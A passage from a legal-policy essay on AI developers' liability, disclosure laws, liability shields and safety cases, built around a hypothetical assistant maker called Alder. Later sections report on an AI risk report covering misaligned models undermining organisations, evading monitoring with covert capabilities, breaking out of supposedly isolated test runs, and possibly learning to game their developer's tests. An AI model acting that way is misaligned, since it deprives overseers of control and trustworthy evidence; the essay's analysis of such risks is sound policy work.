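Silence often isn't safer than candour, though the argument that candour is punished assumes it is. A company that says nothing about a risk can face a failure-to-warn claim like the one Sewell Setzer's mother brought. If she is right that a warning would have led her to keep him off Character.AI, a warning might have prevented both his death and the lawsuit.

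Courts and regulators also punish concealment, often more heavily than the original mistake. The federal safety agency fined GM $35 million, the most the law then allowed, for failing to report the defect. In 2015 GM agreed to forfeit $900 million to settle criminal charges of concealing it. Concealment also counted against Meta in New Mexico.

Ignorance does not protect a company in an ordinary negligence suit either if it should have known of the risk, and other companies' disclosures widen what it should have known. Because OpenAI has published how often its users show signs of suicidal planning, a rival with a similar chatbot can hardly claim that nobody could have predicted such conversations, even if it keeps its own results secret.

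These replies are limited because a court can punish concealment only if it comes to light, and a company that never ran a test has no results to conceal. A plaintiff suing that company has to reconstruct what a test would have found, probably with an expensive expert, instead of quoting the company's own figure. Punitive damages are also harder to justify against a company that didn't know about the risk.

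Liability may discourage companies from studying risks, but it also gives them a reason to remove the ones they find. Even Viscusi, in the Cato Institute's *Does product liability make us safer*, accepts that liability can help when products are less safe than they should be. Which effect on overall safety is stronger depends largely on whether a company can fix the risks it finds.

### Alder's expected liability

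A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose Alder has never tested how its assistant responds to users in crisis, and ten serious injuries a year lead to lawsuits. Each family has a 30% chance of winning $5 million in compensation. One win in ten also brings punitive damages of $20 million, which adds $2 million to the average win. Alder's expected liability is therefore 10 × 30% × $7 million, or $21 million a year.

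Now suppose that Alder tests the assistant and publishes the results. Families can quote the failure rate, so their chance of winning rises to 40%. If Alder acts on the results, punitive damages become no more likely. If it changes nothing, assume that families win half their cases and receive punitive damages in 40% of those wins.

| What Alder does | Suits a year | Chance of a family winning | Average cost of a loss | Expected liability |
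|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never tests | 10 | 30% | $7 million | $21 million |
| Tests, publishes and prevents six injuries in ten | 4 | 40% | $7 million | $11.2 million |
| Tests, publishes and prevents one injury in ten | 9 | 40% | $7 million | $25.2 million |
| Tests, publishes and changes nothing | 10 | 50% | $13 million | $65 million |

Candour saves a developer money if it leads to an effective fix. Even if the testing and the fix cost $5 million a year, Alder spends $16.2 million in total, less than the company that never tested. Even without that cost, the fix has to prevent more than a quarter of the injuries to offset the families' better chance of winning.

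Alder does worst if it publishes the danger and ignores it, but few people would call that a punishment for candour. It might be tempted to test, keep the results secret and change nothing. Suppose Alder would pay the original $21 million if the results stayed secret, but $85 million if they came out, because families would win half their cases and 60% of the wins would bring punitive damages. Secrecy would then be cheaper than publishing and doing nothing only if the chance of exposure were below about 69%. With ten lawsuits a year, most of them likely to reach discovery, the chance is probably higher than that.

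The argument that candour is punished is right about the company that prevents only one injury in ten. Alder has tested in good faith, told the public and done what it could, yet it pays $4.2 million a year more than if it had never tested. This will happen with dangers that nobody yet knows how to remove, such as tricks that get past a model's safeguards, and these are among the dangers the public and other developers most need to hear about.

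But Alder's advantage from not testing depends on the family's chance of winning being 30%. If most of its competitors tested their assistants for self-harm, a family's lawyer could argue that any reasonable developer would have done the same. If that argument raised the chance to 40%, never testing would cost Alder $28 million, more than testing and publishing with a weak fix.

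## Laws that compel or protect disclosure

Alder benefits from never testing only if its competitors don't test either. Legislators can remove that advantage by requiring every developer to disclose what it knows. They can also reduce the legal risk of disclosure by limiting how plaintiffs may use it in court. So far, American states and the European Union have mostly chosen requirements, and most of the protections are still proposals.

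### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, reproduces the text in *California SB 53* (2025).

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such risks and how it uses outside assessors. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model, either separately or as part of a system card. The report states the model's intended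 uses and summarises the risk assessments and their results. The developer may remove trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

These duties concern only catastrophic risks, which are foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape human control. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to publish its figures on users in crisis, and neither Adam Raine's death nor the Tumbler Ridge shooting would clearly count as a "critical safety incident" that a developer must report.

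When such an incident happens, the developer must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The office keeps the reports and summaries confidential and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

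SB 53 also bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or its management of that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts a statement only if it "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Legislators added this exception by amendment, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. An executive who sincerely tells a journalist that a model can't help anyone make a nerve agent, without having asked the testers, has acted in good faith but probably not reasonably.

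A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a LessWrong post, objected that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid the subject, because saying nothing is safer. That is a fair worry about interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary, but large developers must publish a framework and summaries of their assessments. The exception should also cover most forecasts. To punish Dario Amodei for putting the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%, the state would have to show that he didn't believe the figure or had no reasonable grounds for it.

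Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the law. A victim can't collect these penalties, but the law leaves all existing rights and remedies in place, so the victim can quote the published documents in an ordinary negligence suit. The law exempts the confidential reports from public records requests, so a lawyer can't get them from the state that way. It doesn't exempt them from discovery, so the lawyer can demand the developer's copy once the case reaches that stage.

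Private plaintiffs may also be able to enforce SB 53 indirectly. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers sue under the Unfair Competition Law over violations of a federal banking statute, even though Congress had repealed the right to sue under the statute itself. By the same reasoning, someone who lost money or property because a developer ignored its framework could ask a judge to order the developer to follow it. Developers would reply that the legislature left enforcement to the attorney general.

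### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a 2026 amendment brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter than California's law in two respects. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, and the developer has only 72 hours to report an incident. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which may share them with other agencies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. The public can't obtain them through freedom-of-information requests. The Act gives private plaintiffs no right to sue over violations but does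 not affect their other remedies.

The governor of Illinois signed the third of these laws, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that it is the first to require independent audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) exempts the unredacted report and the auditor's working papers from freedom-of-information requests. Like New York, Illinois gives private plaintiffs no right to sue over violations.

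Auditors must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements and the developer's reason for it, which system cards usually don't do. Because the auditor is an outsider, the report is inadmissible hearsay if a plaintiff offers it to prove that the deviation happened, unless the developer adopted it or an exception applies. Publishing a report because the law requires it is weak evidence of adoption. But the developer's summary of the report is its own statement, and the full report shows that the developer had notice of the problem by the date it received the report.

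A more basic weakness of the audits is that they check companies against the companies' own published standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. A developer that promises little can therefore pass easily.

### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those that could cause harm on a large scale. These developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

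Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a "Model Report" by the time it puts a model on the market. It may redact only what national security law requires. The report includes all relevant test results, descriptions of the safeguards and their limitations, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The samples let officials judge the model's answers for themselves and make it harder for a company to play down a bad result.

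Signatories must also report serious incidents in which their model was directly or indirectly involved. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to physical or mental health. They must later explain the causes, including any safeguard failures. Unlike the American laws, the code therefore covers the death of a single user. If a teenager in Lyon killed himself after months of conversation with a chatbot, its developer would have ten days to report the death once it learned, or had reasonable grounds to suspect, that its model had played a part.

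The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information. The AI Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets.

A victim can't sue a developer merely for breaking the code. But under the new Product Liability Directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include parts of the Model Report. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the developer can try to prove otherwise. Plaintiffs in an American lawsuit can demand the Model Report in discovery like any other relevant document.

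| Rules | What the public sees | What only officials normally see | Deadline for incident reports | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework, transparency reports | Incident reports, summaries of internal risks | 15 days | Attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act | Framework, transparency reports | Incident reports, summaries of internal risks | 72 hours | Attorney general |
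| Illinois, SB 315 | Framework, transparency reports, redacted audit | Incident reports, summaries of internal risks | 72 hours | Attorney general |
| EU code | Summaries where necessary | Full Model Reports, incident reports | 2 to 15 days | European Commission, through the AI Act |

### Compliance as evidence of care

A developer can tell the jury that it complied with SB 53, and the jury may take this as evidence that the company was careful. Compliance seldom settles the case, because safety statutes usually set a minimum and a reasonable company may need to do more. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* similarly allows a court to consider compliance with a safety statute and still find the product defective.

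Florida's product liability statute is more favorable to manufacturers. A product is presumed not to be defective if it met government standards that were relevant to the injury and designed to prevent that type of harm. In a case about a teenager's suicide, OpenAI couldn't get this presumption by following SB 53, because SB 53 is about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

Breaking the rules can hurt a developer in court more than following them helps. In California, a court presumes negligence if the defendant violated a statute, the violation caused the injury, and the statute was meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of injury. Relatives of people who died in an AI-assisted biological attack could argue that the developer violated SB 53 by ignoring its own framework. The presumption would help them considerably, but they would still have to prove that following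 the framework would have prevented the attack.

A published framework can also help establish what counts as reasonable care, even without a statute. Suppose Alder's framework promises to delay any model that fails more than 1% of self-harm tests, and Alder releases one that fails 2%. The injured 15-year-old's lawyers would offer the framework as evidence of what Alder thought was necessary. Courts usually admit a company's safety rules for this purpose, but don't treat them as the legal standard. If they did, a company with ambitious rules would be worse off than one with none.

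One company's safety policy can be evidence against another. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies. A plaintiff suing a company without one could argue that publishing and following such a policy is now normal practice. A developer's defense that it did what all the others did is weaker. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radio receivers missed the weather reports and lost their barges in a gale. Few tugboat companies supplied radios then, but the court held the owner responsible because a whole industry can lag behind what ordinary prudence requires.

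All this gives lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague, and the state laws only partly counteract that incentive. New York requires detail, and all three states require developers to publicly justify material changes, so a company can no longer quietly withdraw a promise. But none of the three sets a minimum level of safety that developers must promise.

### Privileges for internal reviews

A privilege lets someone withhold relevant evidence. Since the 1970s, companies have asked courts to recognise one for "self-critical analysis", meaning candid internal reviews of their mistakes. The idea began with *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a judge in Washington, D.C., refused to let a plaintiff see the minutes of meetings where hospital staff had reviewed a patient's treatment. He reasoned that doctors wouldn't criticise one another frankly if their words could be used in a malpractice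 suit.

Most courts have since rejected the privilege or confined it to narrow circumstances. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to apply it to a company's routine pre-accident safety reviews. The court reasoned that companies already have strong reasons to do such reviews, above all to avoid lawsuits over unsafe conditions. California's courts can't create the privilege because the state's Evidence Code leaves new privileges to the legislature, as an appeal court confirmed in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996). Alder therefore can't rely on it to withhold its testers' notes in a California case.

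*Dowling* is persuasive when a review leads to a cheap repair. It is less persuasive when nobody knows how to remove the danger, because a developer that tests honestly may then pay more in damages than one that never tested. But a general privilege would be a poor solution, because it would also protect reviews that found a fixable danger which managers then ignored. In *Grimshaw*, such a privilege might have kept Ford's crash tests from the jury.

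Congress created a more careful version for medicine in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which followed an Institute of Medicine report estimating that medical errors caused 44,000 to 98,000 deaths a year in American hospitals. Hospitals can send analyses of their errors to specialised organisations, which compare reports from many hospitals and suggest improvements. With narrow exceptions, neither courts nor regulators can obtain these analyses. The protection doesn't cover patients' medical records or anything else the hospital keeps separately.

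A disclosure law for AI could protect analyses that developers send to a shared safety body, while leaving chat logs and ordinary test records open to discovery. This would let developers learn from one another's failures, including ones that no single company has managed to fix. Chat logs would serve much the same purpose as medical records in a malpractice suit, since they record what the product did to a particular user.

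They wouldn't show what the company understood. If an Alder analyst explained in March why the assistant kept giving dosage advice, and a girl was hurt in June, the privileged analysis might be the best proof that Alder knew. Companies would also have a reason to send every embarrassing document to the safety body and call it privileged. Hospitals and patients have litigated this boundary for years. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that a hospital couldn't use the federal Act to withhold incident reports that state law required it to keep and the state constitution entitled patients to see. A privilege for AI developers would need a similar limit, so that a company couldn't make a legally required report secret by filing a second copy elsewhere.

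### Liability limits in exchange for transparency

Other proposals would let plaintiffs see the documents but restrict what they can sue for. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from civil suits over errors that arise when doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use their products to serve clients. In return, a developer would have to publish a model card and the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, and document the model's known failures. The developer would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or didn't update the documents within 30 days of discovering a new failure.

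The bill is based on the assumption that an informed professional is the best person to catch an error. A radiologist who knows that a system misses small tumours in dense tissue can check those scans herself, and the patient can still sue her if she doesn't. However, the bill rewards a developer for listing a failure, whether or not the developer fixes it. Suppose a developer could correct the tumour problem for $50,000 but only lists it in the documentation for two years. A patient suing the developer would have to prove recklessness, whereas carelessness would be enough in an ordinary suit. Doctors may also skim the list, much as investors skim risk factors.

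Some 2026 state bills go further. One before the Illinois General Assembly would shield developers that publish safety protocols from liability for catastrophic harm, unless they caused it intentionally or recklessly. These developers could satisfy the bill's safety requirements by agreeing to follow the EU's rules or by making an agreement with a federal agency. This is an odd place to limit liability because, as Weil argues, the threat of lawsuits already deters catastrophes too little, and the bill would weaken that deterrent further. Illinois did enact another bill, SB 315, which does not change victims' existing rights.

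*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) sets out the most detailed scheme. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers against them every year. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that earned a certificate would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

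Ball argues that nobody sues the phone company when a fraudster makes a call, and that AI will be a similarly basic technology. Liability depends on which harms are foreseeable, and he thinks a company that sells intelligence itself can foresee almost any harm. He compares such a company to someone who sells water that gives apes human intelligence, and who would be liable for everything the apes did with that intelligence. He also objects that juries without expertise would write the industry's rules, and that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims.

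The phone comparison is weaker than it looks, because a phone company doesn't write the fraudster's script. Foreseeability would also be less open-ended than Ball fears if courts required a plaintiff to describe the misuse specifically enough to suggest a precaution. His point about how much money reaches victims is stronger. He notes that the federal vaccine injury programme, which pays people from a fund instead of making them sue manufacturers, delivers about 85% of the money to victims. But his own scheme has no such fund, so someone hurt by a user of a certified model would often have a claim only against a criminal who has no money.

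The scheme would also protect certified developers from liability for some risks they knew about. Suppose a certified developer learned in January that a simple trick made its model explain how to poison a water supply, and took until May to block it because the engineers were busy. If someone used the trick in April, the victims would probably have a good case for ordinary negligence but not for gross negligence, so they would get nothing. Their case might also end before discovery, and then nobody outside the company and its auditor would learn about the delay.

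To deter lax auditing, Ball proposes letting the commission revoke the licence of any private body that overlooks serious failures. Every developer that body had certified would then lose protection, so companies would want a strict auditor. A commission might still hesitate to strip protection from five firms because of what one had done.

He also limits the shield in ways that matter for the current lawsuits. It wouldn't cover harm that a model caused while its own developer was using it, so a developer would still be liable for a model that escaped during testing. Nor would it cover claims under consumer protection statutes, so Florida could still sue over OpenAI's adverts. But victims of the Florida State University shooting would lose most of their claims. The position of Adam Raine's parents is less clear, because OpenAI says their son misused ChatGPT and they say the product was defective.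 Misuse is currently one argument among several in that case, but the whole case could depend on it under the shield.

As a softer option, Ball suggests that certification could create a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care. Cases would still reach discovery, and a developer that had ignored a known problem could still lose. But a plaintiff in a negligence suit already has to prove carelessness, so developers might think this protection too small to be worth an annual audit. Ball expects that some would decline certification.

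### Norms for disclosure

Developers can adopt three useful habits without waiting for any of these bills. A fourth improvement needs legislation.

Users, investors and regulators should get the same facts, even if the wording and detail differ. Many claims against developers rest on a contrast between two statements, such as a promise to parents and a failure rate reported to researchers. If Alder tells the AI Office that its safeguards weaken in long conversations, its page for parents should say so too, in words they can understand. Its prospectus shouldn't describe something that has already happened as a possibility. The simplest method is to keep one internal record of test results and incidents and have marketers, lawyers and researchers write from it. Developers can still withhold details that would help an attacker, as long as the omission doesn't make the product look safer than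 it is.

Someone who knows how people misuse the product should check each advert before it runs, because the marketing department may not know that an advert makes a misuse easier to foresee, encourages it, or promises a protection that doesn't work. A reviewer who had read Alder's incident reports would have asked what "never says no" means to a user who wants to hurt herself. The check leaves a record that plaintiffs can demand. This helps a company that changed the advert and hurts one that ran it anyway, which seems right.

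A developer that finds an error in a system card should leave the old version online and state when it discovered the problem, which models are affected and when it released a fix. Because so much depends on when a company knew about a problem, readers are likely to interpret an undated correction in the worst way. Dates also establish when the developer had notice, which can be used against it. But a developer that can show it discovered a problem on 3 March and fixed it on 20 March has good evidence that it acted with care in between, and can rebut a claim that it had known for a year.

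The case for legal protection is strong only for incident reports to regulators. A developer with 72 hours to report has to guess at causes. If a jury may later treat the guess as a confession, lawyers will write the report and include as little as possible. The state laws protect reports from public records requests but not from use in court. The Food and Drug Administration's rules on medical devices come closer to what is needed, because a manufacturer that reports an injury doesn't admit that its device caused it. Legislators could go further and bar plaintiffs from using a report to prove fault or causation.

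The protection should go no further, so chat logs, test results, internal messages and the date the developer learned of the problem should remain available to plaintiffs, even if the report mentions them. Federal law makes a similar distinction for plane crashes. Plaintiffs can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about probable cause, but they can use its investigators' factual reports. If Alder told a regulator within three days that a faulty update had "probably" caused a girl's overdose, her family couldn't read that sentence to the jury. They could still obtain the update, the test that Alder skipped and the conversation, and ask their own expert whether the update caused the overdose.

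## Safety cases that account for the developer's own statements

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It explains why the developer thinks the product is safe enough to sell, which incident reports and test results don't. Safety cases matter in court because the developer has to write down, before anyone is harmed, which dangers it expected and why it went ahead.

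### The parts of a safety case

The maker of a camping stove might claim that the stove is safe for cooking outdoors, arguing that the main dangers are burns and carbon monoxide and that the design keeps both risks low. Its evidence is tip-over tests and gas measurements, and it assumes that people will use the right canister. If campers cook in their tents, the gas measurements are still accurate, but they no longer support the claim because the maker took them in the open air.

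British regulators did much to spread the method. In 1988, explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that each operator be required to convince the regulator that its own platform was safe, instead of mainly following general rules. This approach suits technologies that change faster than anyone can write rules for them, which helps explain its appeal to people who work on AI.

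### The Nimrod Review

A system can have a safety case and still be unsafe. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot-air pipe in a compartment beside one of the tanks. BAE Systems had prepared the plane's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005.

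The government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate the crash. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009) he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have found the danger and prevented the crash. BAE's staff had rated a fuel leak in the compartment as improbable, although the fleet had a long record of leaks. They left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and let their customer believe the work was complete.

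Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe treated the safety case as paperwork. He proposed renaming it a "risk case" and wanted it to be short, easy to understand and written in-house by people who knew the aircraft.

An AI developer could easily repeat this mistake by arguing that its product is safe because hundreds of millions of people already use it. Like 30 years of flying, wide use sounds reassuring but provides little evidence about a rare kind of conversation that nobody has examined.

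### Safety cases for AI

*Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments that an AI developer could make: that its system cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could do harm, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument is the easiest to support with tests, but it stops applying when the developer builds a more capable model.

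The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has helped to write worked examples of safety cases. One, on cyberattacks, starts with the claim that a model would not give criminals much help. It divides this claim by type of attacker, target and assistance, with test tasks for each. If the model fails tasks that are easier than the real attack, it probably can't help much with the attack. In another example, testers make an AI agent that works inside a company try to leak confidential data, and measure how often the safeguards catch it. Google DeepMind committed in 2025 to reviewing a safety case before releasing any model that reaches one of its danger thresholds.

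### A stated use and an advertised one

Nearly all this work concerns catastrophes, where a company's marketing hardly matters. It matters much more for ordinary harm. Suppose Alder's safety team tests the assistant with adults who draft letters and plan meals, and concludes that it is safe for household tasks. The marketing team then advertises that it "never says no" and offers students a free plan. Nobody has lied, but the company is marketing the assistant to students on the basis of tests with adults doing household tasks.

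Alder's lawyers couldn't rely on the narrower description, because courts judge a product's intended use partly from its advertising. The safety case could even help the other side by showing that Alder knew how to test for danger but had not done so for the users its advertising invited.

### Matching the case to the marketing

To close this gap, the developer starts by listing every use it promotes. The list should cover adverts, demonstrations, app-store descriptions, age ratings, sales presentations, posts by paid promoters, and the search terms on which the developer buys adverts. It should also include executives' remarks, even those that only describe what users do. Each entry should give the date, the audience and the use shown.

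The developer should next list the misuses that have appeared in incidents, tests, complaints and other companies' published reports, and describe each specifically enough to suggest a precaution. For example, "teenagers ask about overdoses late in long conversations" suggests testing long conversations.

Each use and misuse then needs a claim, the evidence for it, and an estimate of the risk that remains. Test results often support weaker claims than people assume. If Alder ran 500 self-harm tests and the assistant failed 10, the observed failure rate is 2%, but because of chance alone, the true rate on such tests could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%. If a run of tests produces no failures, the true rate is probably below roughly three divided by the number of tests. Alder would therefore need about 3,000 tests without a failure to claim a rate below one in a thousand, and the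 claim would hold only for conversations like those in the tests.

The developer also has to compare its terms of use with what people do. If the terms forbid medical questions and users ask thousands of them a day, the prohibition isn't a safeguard. The developer can enforce it, or permit the use and make it safe. If it does neither, it should record that it is accepting the risk and why. Treating a written rule as evidence of safety is close to the mistake made in the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft.

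The developer should reopen the safety case whenever an advert, price or audience changes. A price cut can matter as much as a new slogan, because a free plan lets in teenagers who don't have a credit card. It can also bring in more users. At a constant failure rate, ten times as many users in crisis means ten times as many bad replies, so a risk that was tolerable in a small trial may not be tolerable after a national campaign. The developer should also reopen the case after an incident, especially one that the evidence suggested wouldn't happen.

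### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

The best real example so far is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). It covers the company's models in general, including one that Anthropic uses only internally, so it isn't a safety case for a product on sale. It addresses three threats: misalignment, where a model working inside an important organisation deliberately undermines it; AI that speeds up research dangerously; and help with chemical or biological weapons.

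Only the misalignment section has the full structure of a safety case, with definitions, eight numbered claims, sub-claims and a list of limitations. Anthropic divides the risk into types. For each type, it multiplies the probability that the misalignment occurs by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The first claim, on which many of the others depend, is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to misbehave undetected by the company's monitoring. The company acknowledges in the list of limitations that this claim could be wrong.

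Part of the argument is that a misaligned model would have to try several times to do serious damage, so monitoring would catch at least one attempt. This is persuasive if each attempt has an independent chance of being caught. For example, if monitoring caught 30% of attempts, the chance of missing ten in a row would be 0.7^10, or about 3%. But if all ten happened where nobody was looking, monitoring would miss them all.

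A developer's own statements can be incomplete because the developer has missed incidents. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praises Anthropic for disclosing so much, but objects that it had failed to notice its models had internet access in about 141,000 test runs that were supposed to be isolated. Anthropic searched those runs only after a similar failure at OpenAI. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR, the nonprofit evaluator. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January.

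The company found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they were doing, so this evidence does not refute the claim about covert capabilities. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. But these runs were tests, which people normally watch more closely than everyday work, so the case for quick detection is weaker than it looked. A developer should reopen its safety case after such a discovery, even if the case's overall conclusion still holds.

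Anthropic makes its case on the other two threats less formally. The weapons section contains what may be the report's most serious admission. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but for eleven months, until April 2026, the filters did not run on contractors' chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Evidence about the filters on the public product therefore did not apply to those chats.

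### METR's reviews and the redactions

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. Their best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

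In Clymer and colleagues' terms, METR accepted an argument from inability and was unconvinced by the rest. Anthropic therefore needs new evidence to apply the conclusion to its next model. In court, the review would mainly show that Anthropic had notice of the criticism by October.

The October review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. However, the public version of the report left out some examples that METR saw, and those examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A public safety case can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true.

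Redaction affected the research section more. METR had found that the February version did not adequately support its conclusion. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from July's models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. For a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could help other developers move faster.

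That reason for redacting is respectable, since the danger is that AI research speeds up too much, but readers then have to take METR's word for what was removed. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can check their judgement. Cotra, who helped to write METR's report on an OpenAI incident, also thinks that companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. A judge could order Anthropic to give redacted text to a plaintiff's lawyers under a confidentiality order, so redaction protects the company from competitors and the public more than from a lawsuit.

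### What everyday misuse would need

None of this would help Adam Raine's parents or anyone in their position. In the February edition, Anthropic said it was concentrating on a few especially serious catastrophic risks and that its usage policy and other research dealt with the rest. But a usage policy is a list of things customers must not do, and researchers may study a problem without reaching a conclusion about a product. Neither is an argument that a chatbot is safe enough for a 15-year-old.

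A safety case that accounts for the developer's own statements would have to cover particular groups of users, the settings in which they use the product, and the promises that attracted them. System cards supply some of the evidence, but they usually report how often a model fails, not whether that rate is acceptable for the people the company is advertising to.

Everyday harm should be easier to argue about than catastrophe in one respect, because developers can measure it. A developer with millions of users can count complaints, sample conversations with suitable privacy protections, and check whether a fix worked. Anthropic can't count AI catastrophes that haven't happened, so it has to reason about capabilities and intentions. A developer still can't promise that nobody will come to harm, so it needs a rule for how much risk to accept.

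British safety law requires a company to keep reducing a risk until the next precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If Alder could prevent five serious injuries by spending $300,000 a year on better handling of long conversations, it clearly should. It could reasonably refuse to spend $2 billion on having a person read every message if that would prevent one more serious injury. American negligence law also compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, but it doesn't favour safety as strongly, so a company that follows the British rule should usually be able to defend its decision in an American court.

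### Recording doubt, dissent and accepted risk

Anyone writing a safety case should expect an outsider to read it aloud in court. On 10 August 2026, eleven days after Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins, members of Congress sent a letter asking about "any potential negligence" (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). In a follow-up, Casar's office said the unanswered questions included whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of such an incident. A company can answer that question quickly only if it has kept a record of warnings and how it responded to them.

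Doubts in a safety case are most useful when they are specific. An engineer learns nothing from "Further work may be required", and a jury may find it evasive. The author could instead write, "We have run no tests longer than ten messages. The test lead expects more failures in longer ones. We will have results by 1 April." Here the company admits more, but it also shows that it was looking for the problem and had set a date for finishing. The author can write this way without using words like "deathtrap" or avoiding the word "danger".

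Dissent should appear in the dissenter's own words, next to the reply. Anthropic has set some good precedents. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published their argument in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* together with an internal review by two colleagues and an outside review by METR. Both sets of reviewers saw the redacted passages, and Anthropic (2025) asked them whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic also prohibits retaliation against staff who report that it has broken its safety framework. Its August report included a review by Claude, which, according to Mowshowitz, raised the worry that training had taught the models to do well on Anthropic's own tests. A plaintiff would argue that the company adopted the criticism by printing it.

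A decision to accept a risk needs the most care. The record should state what the company knew, which precautions it considered, what each would have cost and prevented, who decided, and when someone will review the decision. Naming the person who decided creates a legal risk, because a signed decision is strong evidence of the senior approval that California requires for punitive damages against a company. But the signature hurts the company only if the decision was bad, because a record of good reasons is its best evidence that it did not consciously disregard anyone's safety.

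### The lawyers' edit

The obvious objection is that any company's lawyers will cut the failure rates from such a safety case, reduce the dissent to "a range of views" and leave an argument that nobody can test. This worry is plausible, since Meta's lawyers allegedly advised researchers to block or soften findings about teenagers.

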